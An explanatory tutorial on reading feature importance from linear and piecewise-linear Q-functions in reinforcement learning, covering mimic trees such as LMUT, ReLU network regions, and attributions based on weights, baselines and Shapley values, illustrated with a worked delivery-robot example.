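# Reading feature importance from linear Q-function models

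## Q-functions that are linear in pieces

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents rely on a Q-function, which estimates the long-run reward that will follow from each available action. In most modern systems the Q-function is a deep neural network, which nobody can read directly. Sometimes, though, it is a weighted sum of a few named quantities, or a collection of such sums, each valid in its own region of the input space. The weights can then be read directly, but how well they explain the agent's actions depends on what one wants explained and on how the regions fit together.

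### States, rewards and Q-values

At each step, the agent observes its current situation, called the state, as a set of features, which are numbers such as a speed or a temperature. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

Suppose the state of a parcel delivery robot has two features, the battery charge b (from 0 to 10) and the distance d to the customer (from 0 to 10 km). The robot has two actions, delivering the parcel now or charging first.

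The next reward alone is a poor guide to which action is better, since an action can bring a reward now and a larger loss later. A robot that sets out on a nearly empty battery, for example, may get stranded halfway. The goal is to maximize the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. Researchers usually discount this sum by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Geramifard, Walsh and colleagues (2013), in *A Tutorial on Linear Function Approximators for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to the economist's view that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends.

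The Q-function gives the expected discounted return of an action:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and follows its policy from then on; r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. "Expected" means averaged over any randomness. A Q-value therefore depends on the policy as well as on the state and the action, because the same action in the same state has a lower Q-value if the agent chooses worse actions afterwards.

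An agent with a Q-function can act greedily by taking the action with the highest Q-value in the current state. Only the order of the values affects this choice. In Mountain Car, a standard test task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) describes a group of states in which the car has almost stopped on the left slope. Pushing right has an average Q-value of −29.4 there, but the greedy agent still chooses it because the other two actions have even lower averages.

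Agents seldom know their Q-function in advance and have to estimate it from experience. The best-known method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The new state is s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the next state is 10, and γ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted next value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so with α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, to 5.5.

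### From one linear formula to many

In a very small problem the agent can keep a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Tables soon become hopeless. Geramifard and colleagues contrast a well-known taxi exercise, which has 500 states, with Go on a 9 × 9 board, which has about 10³⁸, and one of their own test problems, with several unmanned aircraft, has over 150 million state-action pairs. They ask two things of a replacement for the table: its size must not grow with the number of states, and a lesson from one state must carry over to others. A linear function does both:

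Q(s, a) = w_a · x + b_a

The list x holds the features of state s, and the list w_a holds one weight per feature for action a. The dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding the products. The intercept b_a is a constant not tied to any feature. Its subscript distinguishes it from the robot's battery charge b. Every action has its own weights and intercept, so two features and two actions require six numbers, however many states there are.

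A linear formula is rigid because each feature has the same effect per unit everywhere, whatever the values of the other features. For an agent that balances a pole on a cart, fast rotation is bad if the pole is leaning and falling further, but good if it is swinging back upright. No single weight on rotation speed can express both. A designer can add the product of angle and speed as a feature, and the function is still linear in its weights. But to find the effect of speed, a reader must then interpret two weights together, one of them attached to the product.

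The other remedy is to use different formulas in different places. A partition divides the input space into regions, so that every state falls into exactly one of them, and each region has its own weights and intercepts:

Q(s, a) = w_a,r · x + b_a,r, where r is the region that contains s

A piecewise-linear Q-function is evaluated by finding the region that contains the state and applying that region's linear formula. Liu and colleagues' Linear Model U-Tree (LMUT) defines its regions with a decision tree, which splits states by testing one feature at a time and has a linear formula at every leaf. LMUT learns to imitate the Q-values of a deep network. It uses a separate tree for each action, so the regions can differ between actions. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, are also piecewise-linear, usually with far more regions.

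In a tree, neighbouring formulas can give different Q-values where their regions meet, so a tiny change in one feature can move a state across a split and make its Q-value jump.

### The delivery robot

The robot's Q-function has one split, on the battery, and both actions share it. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Action | Battery above 3 | Battery at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
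| Deliver | 20 + 0.5b − 2d | 2 + 4b − 2d |
| Charge | 14 + 0.5b − 1.5d | 12 + 0.5b − 1.5d |

In state A the battery stands at 8 and the customer is 2 km away. The battery is above 3, so the middle column applies:

- Q(deliver) = 20 + 0.5 × 8 − 2 × 2 = 20 + 4 − 4 = 20
- Q(charge) = 14 + 0.5 × 8 − 1.5 × 2 = 14 + 4 − 3 = 15

The greedy robot delivers.

In state B the customer is again 2 km away, but the battery stands at 2, and the right-hand column applies:

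- Q(deliver) = 2 + 4 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2 + 8 − 4 = 6
- Q(charge) = 12 + 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 2 = 12 + 1 − 3 = 10

Here the greedy robot charges.

### Why people want to read the weights

Linear Q-functions are appealing in fields where someone has to approve a decision rule before it can be used. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider such fields, including medicine and marketing, in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*. Agents in these fields often have to learn from a fixed record of past decisions. The researchers argue that each coefficient in a linear Q-function reflects the weight of a feature, and that domain experts can trace how states and actions affect the quality of a decision. They are wary of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards, because the explaining model may match the opaque one's outputs while relying on different features, and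 an explanation that was faithful everywhere would be as hard to read as the original.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that linear models are clearer but usually make worse decisions, because the true relationships are often not linear. Their linear method nevertheless matched or beat the methods they compared it with, in simulations and on data from the video platform Kuaishou and the shopping site Taobao. How much worse a linear model's decisions are therefore depends on the task and the fitting method.

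*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fits a linear or quadratic estimate of value to the features of the state and uses it to shape the rewards during training. On a small taxi task, the fitted weights identified having the passenger on board as a subgoal, as a person would have. *ReShap* (2026) gives readable linear formulas for the actions in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. One formula has a weight of 37.1 on vertical velocity and 6.66 on height. The formulas come from logistic regression, a method for sorting cases into classes, and they mark where the policy prefers one action to another. Although they look like lines from a linear Q-function, their scores are not amounts of future reward.

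That difference is easy to miss. Liu and colleagues write that a Q-value from their tree "can be explained by the feature weights", because it comes from a single linear formula. Strictly, this claim is about a predicted value, but people who ask for an agent's reasons usually want to know about its behaviour.

### Three questions

At least three different questions hide behind the request to say which features were important.

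*What made this value high?* Someone might ask why delivering is worth 20 in state A. The formula that produced that one number is enough to answer this.

To explain why the robot delivers instead of charging, we need the formulas for both actions, because the greedy rule compares their Q-values.

A buyer of the robot may care little about state A and want to know whether battery or distance matters more overall across the robot's working life. Answering that requires looking at every region and deciding which states to count and how heavily to weight them.

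Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show how much the answers can differ. They distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. The question about a high value concerns a prediction, and the question about a choice concerns behaviour. They divide credit among features using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on an output over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

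Their example shows that the same features can affect a self-driving car's predicted return, its action and its actual reward differently. The car passes two road signs and follows their arrows. The first sign has an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arrival gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. At the first sign, an observer who can read neither the arrow nor the distance would predict the average return, 8.5. Either feature is enough to identify the sign and lower the prediction to 8, so the two features share the change of −0.5 equally, at −0.25 each. The probability of turning right rises from 0.5 with nothing known to 1 once either feature is known, so each feature contributes +0.25. Neither feature changes the reward the car collects, because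 the left and right routes from this junction to the goal are equally long.

Noughts and crosses is a starker case, because when an agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, every game ends in a draw and every state has the same expected return, zero. Beechey and colleagues consider a position in which the agent must block immediately or lose. An explanation of the predicted value gives no credit to any of the nine squares, even though the opponent's two marks force the move. They warn that earlier work explaining value functions in this way could be misread as explaining behaviour.

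However, their example uses the value of a state, while a Q-function gives a value for each action. It assigns a draw to the blocking move and a loss to the others, so the information about the choice lies in the comparison between actions. Someone who studies only the value of the blocking move will miss it.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they try to explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. The survey places trees that imitate a network, including LMUT, under whole policies, and treats explanations of single actions as derivable from them. The reverse, explaining a policy by averaging the explanations of single states, fails for the road signs. Each feature raises the predicted return by 0.25 at the second sign and lowers it by 0.25 at the first, and the car passes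 both signs equally often, so the average is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with their definitions, a feature's credit for a prediction, or for the probability of an action, always averages to zero over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Other weightings of the states may give a useful summary, but somebody has to choose one, and the choice determines what "overall" importance means.

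## Fitting a piecewise-linear model to a trained agent

When an agent's Q-function is a deep network, reading feature importance from linear weights requires deriving those weights from the network first. One way is mimic learning, which trains a simpler model, such as a linear model U-tree (LMUT), to reproduce the network's outputs. For a ReLU network, a more direct way is to use the network's own weights to compute the linear formula it follows around a given state.

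Liu and colleagues trained the continuous U-tree, a forerunner of LMUT, to learn tasks directly, without a network. On Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the tree averaged 20.93 per game, compared with 175.52 for a deep network. On Mountain Car it scored −200, which means the car never reached the top in the time allowed.

### Collecting the network's Q-values

An agent grew McCallum's original U-tree as it learned a task. Uther and Veloso's continuous U-tree extended it to continuous features, but each leaf still held a constant. Quinlan's M5 has linear formulas in its leaves but needs a complete dataset before it starts. LMUT combines M5's linear leaves with the U-trees' ability to keep growing as data arrives.

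Each data point is a state and an action, labelled with the network's Q-value for that pair. Liu and colleagues gathered the data in two ways. In experience training, they recorded every state and action that occurred while the network was learning, including many states from early on, when it performed poorly. They then used the finished network to compute the Q-value of every pair.

In active play, the finished network acts in the environment and supplies a Q-value at each step. Its actions are random at first, so that the data cover many states, and the share of random actions then falls to zero. This method works without a record of the network's training. It also saves memory. A single Flappy Bird screen has 6,400 pixels, and 32 GB held only 20,000 steps of recorded play.

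Either way, the labels are the network's predictions, not rewards the agent collected. If the network overestimates an action, a tree that closely matches it will overestimate that action too.

### Growing the tree

Each action's tree begins as a single leaf, and the algorithm repeats the same steps for every batch of new records:

1. It sends each record down the tree for its action, to the leaf whose region contains the state.
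2. It adjusts the weights in each leaf by gradient descent, which moves them a little at a time in the direction that reduces the squared error.
3. If a leaf's fit has stopped improving by enough, it looks for a split, and makes at most one per leaf in each batch.
4. It gives each new leaf a copy of the parent's weights, then adjusts the copy using only the records that fall in that leaf.

The adjustment in step 2 adds α × error × feature value to each weight, where α is the step size and the error is the network's Q-value minus the tree's. Suppose a leaf in the robot's tree for delivering still predicts 10 everywhere, with both weights at zero, and the network's value for state A is 20, so the error is 10. With α = 0.01, the battery weight rises by 0.01 × 10 × 8 = 0.8, the distance weight by 0.2 and the intercept by 0.1. The prediction for state A is now 10.1 + 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.9,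 much closer to 20. But the distance weight should have fallen, because distance makes delivering less valuable, and only records with other distances can correct it.

LMUT chooses splits that group records with similar Q-values. *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (Green and Sheppard, 2024) describes how LMUT sorts the records by each feature in turn and tries a split halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. The best split leaves the lowest average variance in the two groups.

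Suppose the data contains four records of the robot delivering, one for each combination of battery level (2 or 8) and customer distance (2 or 6 km). The robot's formulas give Q-values of 6 and −2 on the low battery, and 20 and 12 on the high one. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean of 9, is 65. A split on the battery separates 6 and −2 from 20 and 12. Each pair has a variance of 16, so the split reduces the variance by 49. A split on distance pairs 6 with 20 and −2 with 12. Each of these pairs has a variance of 49, so the reduction is only 16. The algorithm therefore splits on the battery at 5, halfway between 2 and 8. The robot's actual boundary is at 3, but the algorithm can't locate it without records of battery levels between 2 and 8.

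This criterion ignores the linear formulas. Suppose an action's value rises linearly with battery charge and bends only with distance. A split on battery charge may still reduce the variance most, even though one linear formula could capture the battery's effect. A split in an LMUT is therefore not reliable evidence that the network behaves differently on either side. Liu and colleagues considered choosing splits by how much they improved the linear fit, but earlier work had found that this made the final trees harder to understand. They also tried a statistical test that compares whole distributions of Q-values, which worked about as well as variance but took much longer.

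Copying the parent's weights is meant to make the tree smoother, since neighbouring leaves that start from the same formula tend to end up with similar ones. However, Green and Sheppard found that their trees performed very poorly with inherited weights. They attribute this to the parent's weights having been fitted partly to records that now belong to the other leaf. Starting each new leaf from small random weights worked much better. A leaf then needs enough data to learn its formula from scratch, so they required at least 20 records per weight before considering a split. For Cart Pole, with four features and an intercept, that means 100 records.

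### Fidelity and play

Liu and colleagues compared LMUT with other trees on fidelity to the network and on how well they played. They measured fidelity as the average absolute difference between a tree's Q-values and the network's, on records that the tree had not seen. They measured play by letting each tree choose actions greedily for 100 games and averaging the reward. The trees in the table below learned from recorded training experience unless the table mentions active play.

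| Model | Mountain Car: error | Mountain Car: score | Cart Pole: error | Cart Pole: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | – | −126.43 | – | 175.52 |
| LMUT, active play | 0.475 | −149.91 | 14.230 | 147.91 |
| LMUT | 0.467 | −154.57 | 13.825 | 145.80 |
| CART, constant leaves | 0.284 | −157.19 | 15.973 | 100.52 |
| M5, linear leaves | 0.183 | −178.72 | 19.062 | 49.99 |
| M5, constant leaves | 0.265 | −200.00 | 25.744 | 65.59 |

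On fidelity alone, M5 with linear leaves is the best choice for Mountain Car. Its error is well under half of LMUT's, and it has about 240 leaves compared with LMUT's roughly 620. On Cart Pole, LMUT has the lowest error. CART, a standard method for growing trees with constant leaves, has the second-lowest error but needs more than 55,000 leaves. On Flappy Bird, M5 again has a lower error than LMUT, at 0.016 compared with 0.019.

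When the models played the games, LMUT came closest to the network's performance in all three, including the two in which M5 had the lower error. In Mountain Car, the M5 tree with constant leaves matched the network's Q-values more closely than LMUT did, but it never got the car up the hill. In Cart Pole, M5 with linear leaves had a lower error than M5 with constant leaves but a worse score.

### Why a close copy can play badly

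A mimic that approximates the network's Q-values well may still choose different actions, because the greedy choice depends on the differences between those values. Suppose the robot's battery is at 3 and the customer is 2 km away. Delivering is worth 2 + 12 − 4 = 10 and charging is worth 12 + 1.5 − 3 = 10.5, so the robot should charge. A mimic that overestimates delivering by 0.3 and underestimates charging by 0.3 values them at 10.3 and 10.2, so it delivers instead.

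In state A, delivering has a value of 20 and charging has a value of 15. If a mimic puts delivering 2 too low and charging 2 too high, it gets 18 and 17 and still makes the right choice. An error of any size that raises both values equally leaves the choice unchanged. The mimic is certain to choose the same action if each error is smaller than half the gap between the values of the best and next-best actions. In Mountain Car, every step subtracts 1 from the return, so one wasted step should lower the value by roughly 1, and even M5's error of 0.183 is not negligible by comparison.

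An agent loses little from a single mistake in a near tie. In the example above, the robot loses 0.5. That figure holds only if the agent follows the network's policy from then on, but the mimic follows its own policy. Its mistakes can add up and take it into states that its training data did not cover.

Some mistakes also lose far more reward than others. If the pole falls in Cart Pole, the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a task in which a policy that disagrees with the expert in a vanishing share of states earns nothing, while one that disagrees in a sizeable share earns almost as much as the expert. The paper's method, VIPER, therefore trains a tree mainly on states where a bad choice would lose a lot of reward. It samples each state in proportion to the difference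 in value between the best and worst actions. For the robot, this difference is 5 in state A, 4 in state B and 0.5 in the near tie, so state A would appear ten times as often as the near tie. However, the leaves of VIPER's tree hold actions, so they have no weights to read.

VIPER also runs the tree in the environment and labels the states it reaches with the actions the network would have taken. In LMUT's active play, the network chooses the actions, so the tree is never trained on states reached through its own mistakes.

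Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for why the M5 and CART trees play poorly. These trees fit the whole training history equally, including the many bad moves the network made at first, while LMUT processes the records in order and ends up fitting the recent ones more closely. They observed the M5 and CART trees choosing badly at key moments, such as when the pole was tilting at high speed. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, since the methods also differ in how they split and fit their leaves.

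Measuring how often a mimic picks the network's action, instead of comparing Q-values, still does not reliably predict how well the mimic plays. *ReShap* reports that on LunarLander a decision tree agreed with a Q-network in 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of the network's return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) found a similar mismatch in two Atari games. A model with 82.9% agreement played MsPacman poorly, while one with 54.7% agreement outperformed the network it imitated at RoadRunner.

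For this reason, *ReShap* treats return as the main measure, which makes sense when the simple model will replace the network. But a mimic that gets twice the network's return is a poor copy for understanding the network, and its weights may reflect a strategy that the network does not have.

### Robust agents and pruned trees

How well a mimic plays depends partly on the agent it imitates. For each of three tasks, Green and Sheppard trained two networks that scored nearly the same. They added random noise to each network's Q-values to see how much it could tolerate, called the more tolerant network more robust, and trained LMUTs on both.

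On Cart Pole, both networks had a perfect score of 500. Trees that imitated the more robust network scored between 54 and 75, depending on the pruning. Trees that imitated the other network scored between 15 and 19, no better than acting at random. On Mountain Car, the trees for the more robust network scored about −154, not far from the network's own −141, while the other trees never got the car to the top. The results were mixed on the third task, swinging a two-jointed chain up to a target height.

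The trees that failed did not copy their networks' Q-values especially badly. With the same pruning, the Cart Pole tree that scored 15 had a lower median error (1.13) than the tree that scored 75 (1.34). Green and Sheppard conclude that the tree's mistakes lead to states where the less robust network never learned to act well, so even an accurate copy of its Q-values doesn't help there.

In their Mountain Car results, the median error was also higher for the trees that succeeded (above 460) than for those that failed (between 130 and 160), but these errors are harder to interpret. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, no true Q-value can be lower than −100, so the networks' values or the trees' must have been far outside the possible range. Errors from two such networks may not be on the same scale.

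The researchers also tested two kinds of pruning. Pre-pruning, which leaves a leaf unsplit if its error is already below a threshold, made no consistent difference. Post-pruning happens after training. Every inner node keeps the linear formula it had before it split, and if that formula predicts fresh data better than all the leaves below it, the algorithm removes those leaves. For the less robust Cart Pole network, post-pruning cut the average number of leaves from 121 to 64 and the median error from 3.30 to 1.20, but the score stayed at the level of random play. Across the three tasks, post-pruning either improved fidelity or left it about the same, while play improved in some cases and worsened in others. Green and Sheppard recommend growing the full tree, pruning a copy, and testing both.

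Their best Cart Pole tree scored only 75 out of 500, whereas Liu and colleagues' LMUT came within about 16% of its network's score. The tasks and networks were not identical, but the gap is a reason not to assume the original results are typical.

### Trees that imitate a policy

Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, lists 17 works that use a decision tree as a stand-in for a trained agent. Only two of them approximate Q-values, LMUT and *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation* (Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues, 2020), and both grow one tree per action. The other 15 imitate the policy, so their trees output actions.

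Some of these policy trees have linear leaves and can closely resemble an LMUT. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) used such a tree to imitate a network that steers a ship into its berth. The network's nine inputs include the ship's speed and its position relative to the berth and the nearest obstacle. Its five outputs are the forces of three thrusters and the angles of two of them. A weight in this tree is therefore the change in force or angle per unit of a feature, and does not measure future reward.

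A single tree predicts all five outputs. To choose a split, the algorithm fits linear formulas on both sides and compares the errors, so unlike LMUT it looks for places where one formula is not enough. It tries a grid of thresholds, slightly randomized so that repeated runs produce different trees. Gjærum and colleagues limited the number of leaves instead of the depth, so the tree could grow deep only where the policy was complicated. They started from randomly sampled states, let the first tree steer the ship, and added data from the attempts that failed.

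The finished tree has 681 leaves at depths of 5 to 15. Over 1,000 simulated dockings, its average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each output's range, and it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network. The largest errors usually came early, far from the harbour. The tree and the network behaved most differently in the runs where the network failed, which are the runs an investigator would most want to understand. The researchers accept that the tree is too large for a person to understand as a whole, although each part is readable.

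*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer regions. Its trees use slanted splits, which test a weighted sum of features instead of a single feature. One slanted split can follow a diagonal boundary, where an ordinary tree needs a staircase of splits. The method removes features that hardly affect the fit, then merges neighbouring regions when one formula predicts nearly as well as two. It also lets the rules control the agent and retrains them on states where they differ strongly from the network.

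In a version of Mountain Car where the agent chooses how hard to push, two rules match the network's performance. With x for position and v for velocity, the push is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other. Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's closest competitor was Cubist, a descendant of M5, but Cubist's models were consistently larger. The researchers also found that lower error did not always lead to better play, because small deviations build up over time. Slanted splits make a model harder to interpret, because the reader must make sense of the weights in the splits as well as those in the formulas.

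### The formulas inside a ReLU network

A mimic's weights belong to the mimic. The network's own weights in a given state depend on which of its ReLU units are on, meaning that their input is positive, and which are off. Here is a small invented network for the value of delivering, with two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, b − 3)

h₂ = max(0, d − 0.5b)

Q(deliver) = 10 + 2h₁ − 4h₂

In state A, with b = 8 and d = 2, the first unit receives 5 and is on. The second receives −2 and is off. The Q-value is 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. As long as the first unit stays on and the second stays off, h₁ equals b − 3 and h₂ equals 0, so Q = 10 + 2(b − 3) = 4 + 2b. In state B, with b = 2 and d = 2, only the second unit is on, and Q = 10 − 4(d − 0.5b) = 10 + 2b − 4d = 6. Two units have four on-off patterns, and each pattern has its own region and formula:

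| First unit | Second unit | Q(deliver) |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | 4 + 2b |
| off | on | 10 + 2b − 4d |
| on | on | 4 + 4b − 4d |
| off | off | 10 |

These formulas are exact. They also agree wherever two regions meet, so the Q-value never jumps as it can in a tree.

This network gives the same values as the robot's original formulas in states A and B, but its weights are different. In state A the original weights are 0.5 for the battery and −2 for distance, while the network's are 2 and 0. An extra kilometre lowers the value of delivering by 2 in the original formula, but has no effect in the network until the customer is more than 4 km away. Yi and colleagues worried about this danger, which can arise even when the Q-values match perfectly. The weights agree only if a mimic matches the network throughout the neighbourhood of a state, and the fidelity figures above measure only the values.

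The same calculation works for networks of any depth. The general rule, given in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022), is to delete the connections that leave inactive units, then multiply the remaining weight matrices from the output back to the input. This gives one weight per feature. The set of active units identifies the region.

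### How many regions a trained network has

Trained networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. Cohan and colleagues cite Hanin and Rolnick, who found that the average number of regions is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. Hanin and Rolnick also found that the average distance from a point to the edge of its region depends on the number of units, not the number of layers.

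This bound is about 4,000 regions for a network with 64 units and the two inputs of Mountain Car. It is more than 10³⁵ for a network with 128 units and the 17 inputs of Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot.

An agent visits only a tiny part of such a space, so Cohan and colleagues counted the boundaries that lie along its path. They trained policy networks with 32 to 192 units on four simulated movement tasks and joined successive states with straight lines. The number of boundaries crossed was roughly proportional to the number of units and slightly higher for deeper networks.

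The researchers had expected training to produce much finer regions along the paths that the agent uses most, since small regions allow fine control. But the number of boundary crossings along the final path rose by only about 50%, and the density there was similar to that along paths of random actions. Most of the agent's skill must therefore come from adjusting the formulas and moving the boundaries rather than from adding many new regions. Value networks for Half Cheetah developed in much the same way. These networks predict the value of a state, so the finding is only indirect evidence about Q-networks.

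Later work has tried to avoid listing every region. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) works through a network layer by layer to find the most probable on-off patterns for a given distribution of inputs. An investigator could use such a method to focus on the regions an agent is likely to enter.

A ReLU network can also be converted into a tree without any loss. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a network with one output is equivalent to a tree with slanted splits, each testing whether a unit is on. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted networks for Mountain Car and Cart Pole in under a minute each, leaving out branches that no input could reach. The size of their trees grows as a power of the layer width, and the exponent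 rises with the number of inputs and layers. They wanted trees for computers to check, and some checks ran up to 21 times faster than on the original network. A person would gain much less, because an exact tree is as complicated as the original network.

The choice is between a few approximate regions and a very large number of exact ones. For a single decision, the exact formula is better because it takes little computation and has no copying error, but it may stop applying after a slight change in the state. A description of the agent's overall behaviour has to use fewer regions, though the number still varies widely, from the two rules that suffice for Mountain Car to the 681 leaves of the docking tree.

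## Weights times inputs inside one region

In state B the battery level is 2, the customer is 2 km away, and delivering is worth 2 + 4b − 2d = 2 + 8 − 4 = 6. We could measure the battery's importance by its weight, 4, which is how much the value changes per unit of battery, or by the weight times the input, 8, which is how much the battery term adds to the total.

### Sensitivity and contribution

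The battery's weight is its sensitivity. In every state of the region, the value of delivering rises by 4 for each extra unit of charge if the distance stays the same. The battery's contribution changes with the charge, and in state B it is 4 × 2 = 8. Distance has a sensitivity of −2 and contributes −4 in state B, and the intercept adds the remaining 2.

A feature with a large weight contributes nothing when the feature is zero. If the battery is empty, its contribution is 4 × 0 = 0 and delivering is worth 2 − 4 = −2. The value is so low because the battery has no charge, but the battery would seem irrelevant to someone who looked only at contributions.

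Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the weight to describe a linear model as a whole and the product to describe a single prediction. They point out that the product is an implicit comparison with an input of zero. The 8 is the difference between the formula's value at a battery of 2 and its value at a battery of 0. That comparison makes sense for a battery, where zero means empty, but less sense for a temperature in Celsius.

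Both numbers apply only inside the region. Raising the battery from 2 to 3 adds 4, which matches the weight. Raising it from 2 to 4 crosses the split and adds 12 instead of the 8 expected from the weight.

### Shares of the total

Gjærum and colleagues turned the contributions in their ship-docking tree into shares, so that an operator could see at each moment which features were driving the thrusters:

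I_f = a_f x_f / Σ |a_j x_j|

Here a_f is the weight of feature f and x_f is its value. The denominator sums absolute values, so the absolute values of the shares add up to 1 and each share keeps its sign. For delivering in state B, the battery's share is 8/12, or 67%, and the distance's share is −33%.

The shares leave out the intercept and the overall size of the contributions. Charging in state B is worth 12 + 1 − 3 = 10, which gives the battery a share of 25% and distance a share of −75%. These shares don't show that the intercept is far larger than both contributions together. They also make distance look more than twice as important for charging as for delivering, although it lowers the value of charging by 3 and the value of delivering by 4. If every weight were a hundred times smaller, the shares would be the same, even though the features would hardly affect the value. Shares can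 rank the features of one formula in one state, but comparing states or actions requires the contributions themselves.

The docking results also show how much a feature's share depends on where its zero lies. In roughly the first 250 steps, the ship's position and heading relative to the berth mattered most. Once the ship had arrived, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle had the largest shares, while the ship's coordinates relative to the berth barely changed. The obstacle features may have had the largest shares because the coordinates are measured from the berth, so near the berth the coordinates and their contributions are close to zero, whatever their weights. Gjærum and colleagues consider the shares correct, on the grounds that the features that were still changing must have caused the changes in the output. That explanation is less likely because a share does not measure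 change. For example, a feature that stays at 5 with a weight of 2 contributes 10 at every step.

### Units and zero points

Two short calculations show what happens when someone records the same feature differently.

- **A new unit.** If x′ = cx, then wx = (w/c)x′, so the weight changes and the contribution does not.
- **A new zero point.** If x′ = x − k, then wx = wx′ + wk, so the weight stays the same, while the contribution falls by wk and the intercept rises by wk.

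If battery charge is measured in percent, its value in state B is 20 and its weight is 0.4, so its contribution is still 8. If distance is measured in metres, its weight shrinks from −2 to −0.002. Ranking features by their raw weights therefore depends partly on the units, so analysts often standardise the weights first.

Suppose the robot records the charge it has used, u = 10 − b, instead of the charge it has left. The formula becomes 2 + 4(10 − u) − 2d = 42 − 4u − 2d. In state B, u is 8, so the battery contributes −32 rather than 8. The weight changes sign because u runs in the opposite direction to b, and the contribution changes in size because the zero point has moved. The robot, the state and the Q-value of 6 are unchanged, but the battery, which was the main factor in favour of delivering, now counts as by far the largest factor against it.

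Chen and Covert's team give an example with a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. Gender contributes 0 to a man's prediction if the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1, although the model and the man are the same.

### Measuring from a baseline

The remedy is to choose an explicit reference point, or baseline. A feature's contribution is then its weight times its difference from the baseline, w(x − baseline). Recoding the feature doesn't change this contribution, because the recoding applies to the baseline too. *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines additive attributions as summing to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Here, the reference output is the formula's value at the baseline.

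The table shows four accounts of the same Q-value. Distance is measured from zero throughout, and each row adds up to 6.

| How the battery is measured | Battery | Distance | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge left, from 0 | +8 | −4 | 2 |
| Charge used, from 0 | −32 | −4 | 42 |
| Charge left, from the region's mean of 1.5 | +2 | −4 | 8 |
| Charge left, from the overall mean of 5 | −12 | −4 | 22 |

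The last two rows differ because they use different baselines. A battery of 2 is slightly better than usual for a low-battery state but much worse than usual for the robot overall.

Another problem with the last row is that a battery of 5 lies outside the region, where the formula does not hold. For a customer 2 km away, the formula gives delivering a value of 18, while the robot's Q-function gives 18.5. The error happens to be small here, but with a baseline of 8, the low-battery formula gives 30 when the true value is 20. The battery's contribution would then come out as −24 when the actual difference is −14. A region's formula can only support comparisons with baselines inside that region.

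### The Shapley value of a linear formula

Shapley values give the same expression, with the average state as the baseline. Calculating them means revealing the features one at a time, which requires a prediction for the case where only some features are known. The usual choice is the expected output given the known features. For a formula with intercept c and a set S of known features, this is

v(S) = c + Σ w_j x_j (for j in S) + Σ w_j μ_j (for j not in S)

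where μ_j is the mean of feature j. This step uses two assumptions. Because the formula is linear, its expected value depends only on the expected value of each feature. And if the features are independent, the known ones carry no information about the others, so each unknown feature keeps its ordinary mean.

Revealing feature j replaces w_j μ_j with w_j x_j. The prediction changes by w_j(x_j − μ_j), whichever features are already known, so the average over all orders is

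φ_j = w_j(x_j − μ_j)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) sets out this proof.

Suppose the robot's low-battery states have a mean battery of 1.5 and a mean distance of 5 km. With neither feature known, the predicted value of delivering is 2 + 6 − 10 = −2. In state B, revealing the battery raises it to 0, and revealing the distance then raises it to 6. In the other order, revealing the distance raises it to 4, and revealing the battery then raises it to 6. Either way, the battery contributes +2 and the distance contributes +6.

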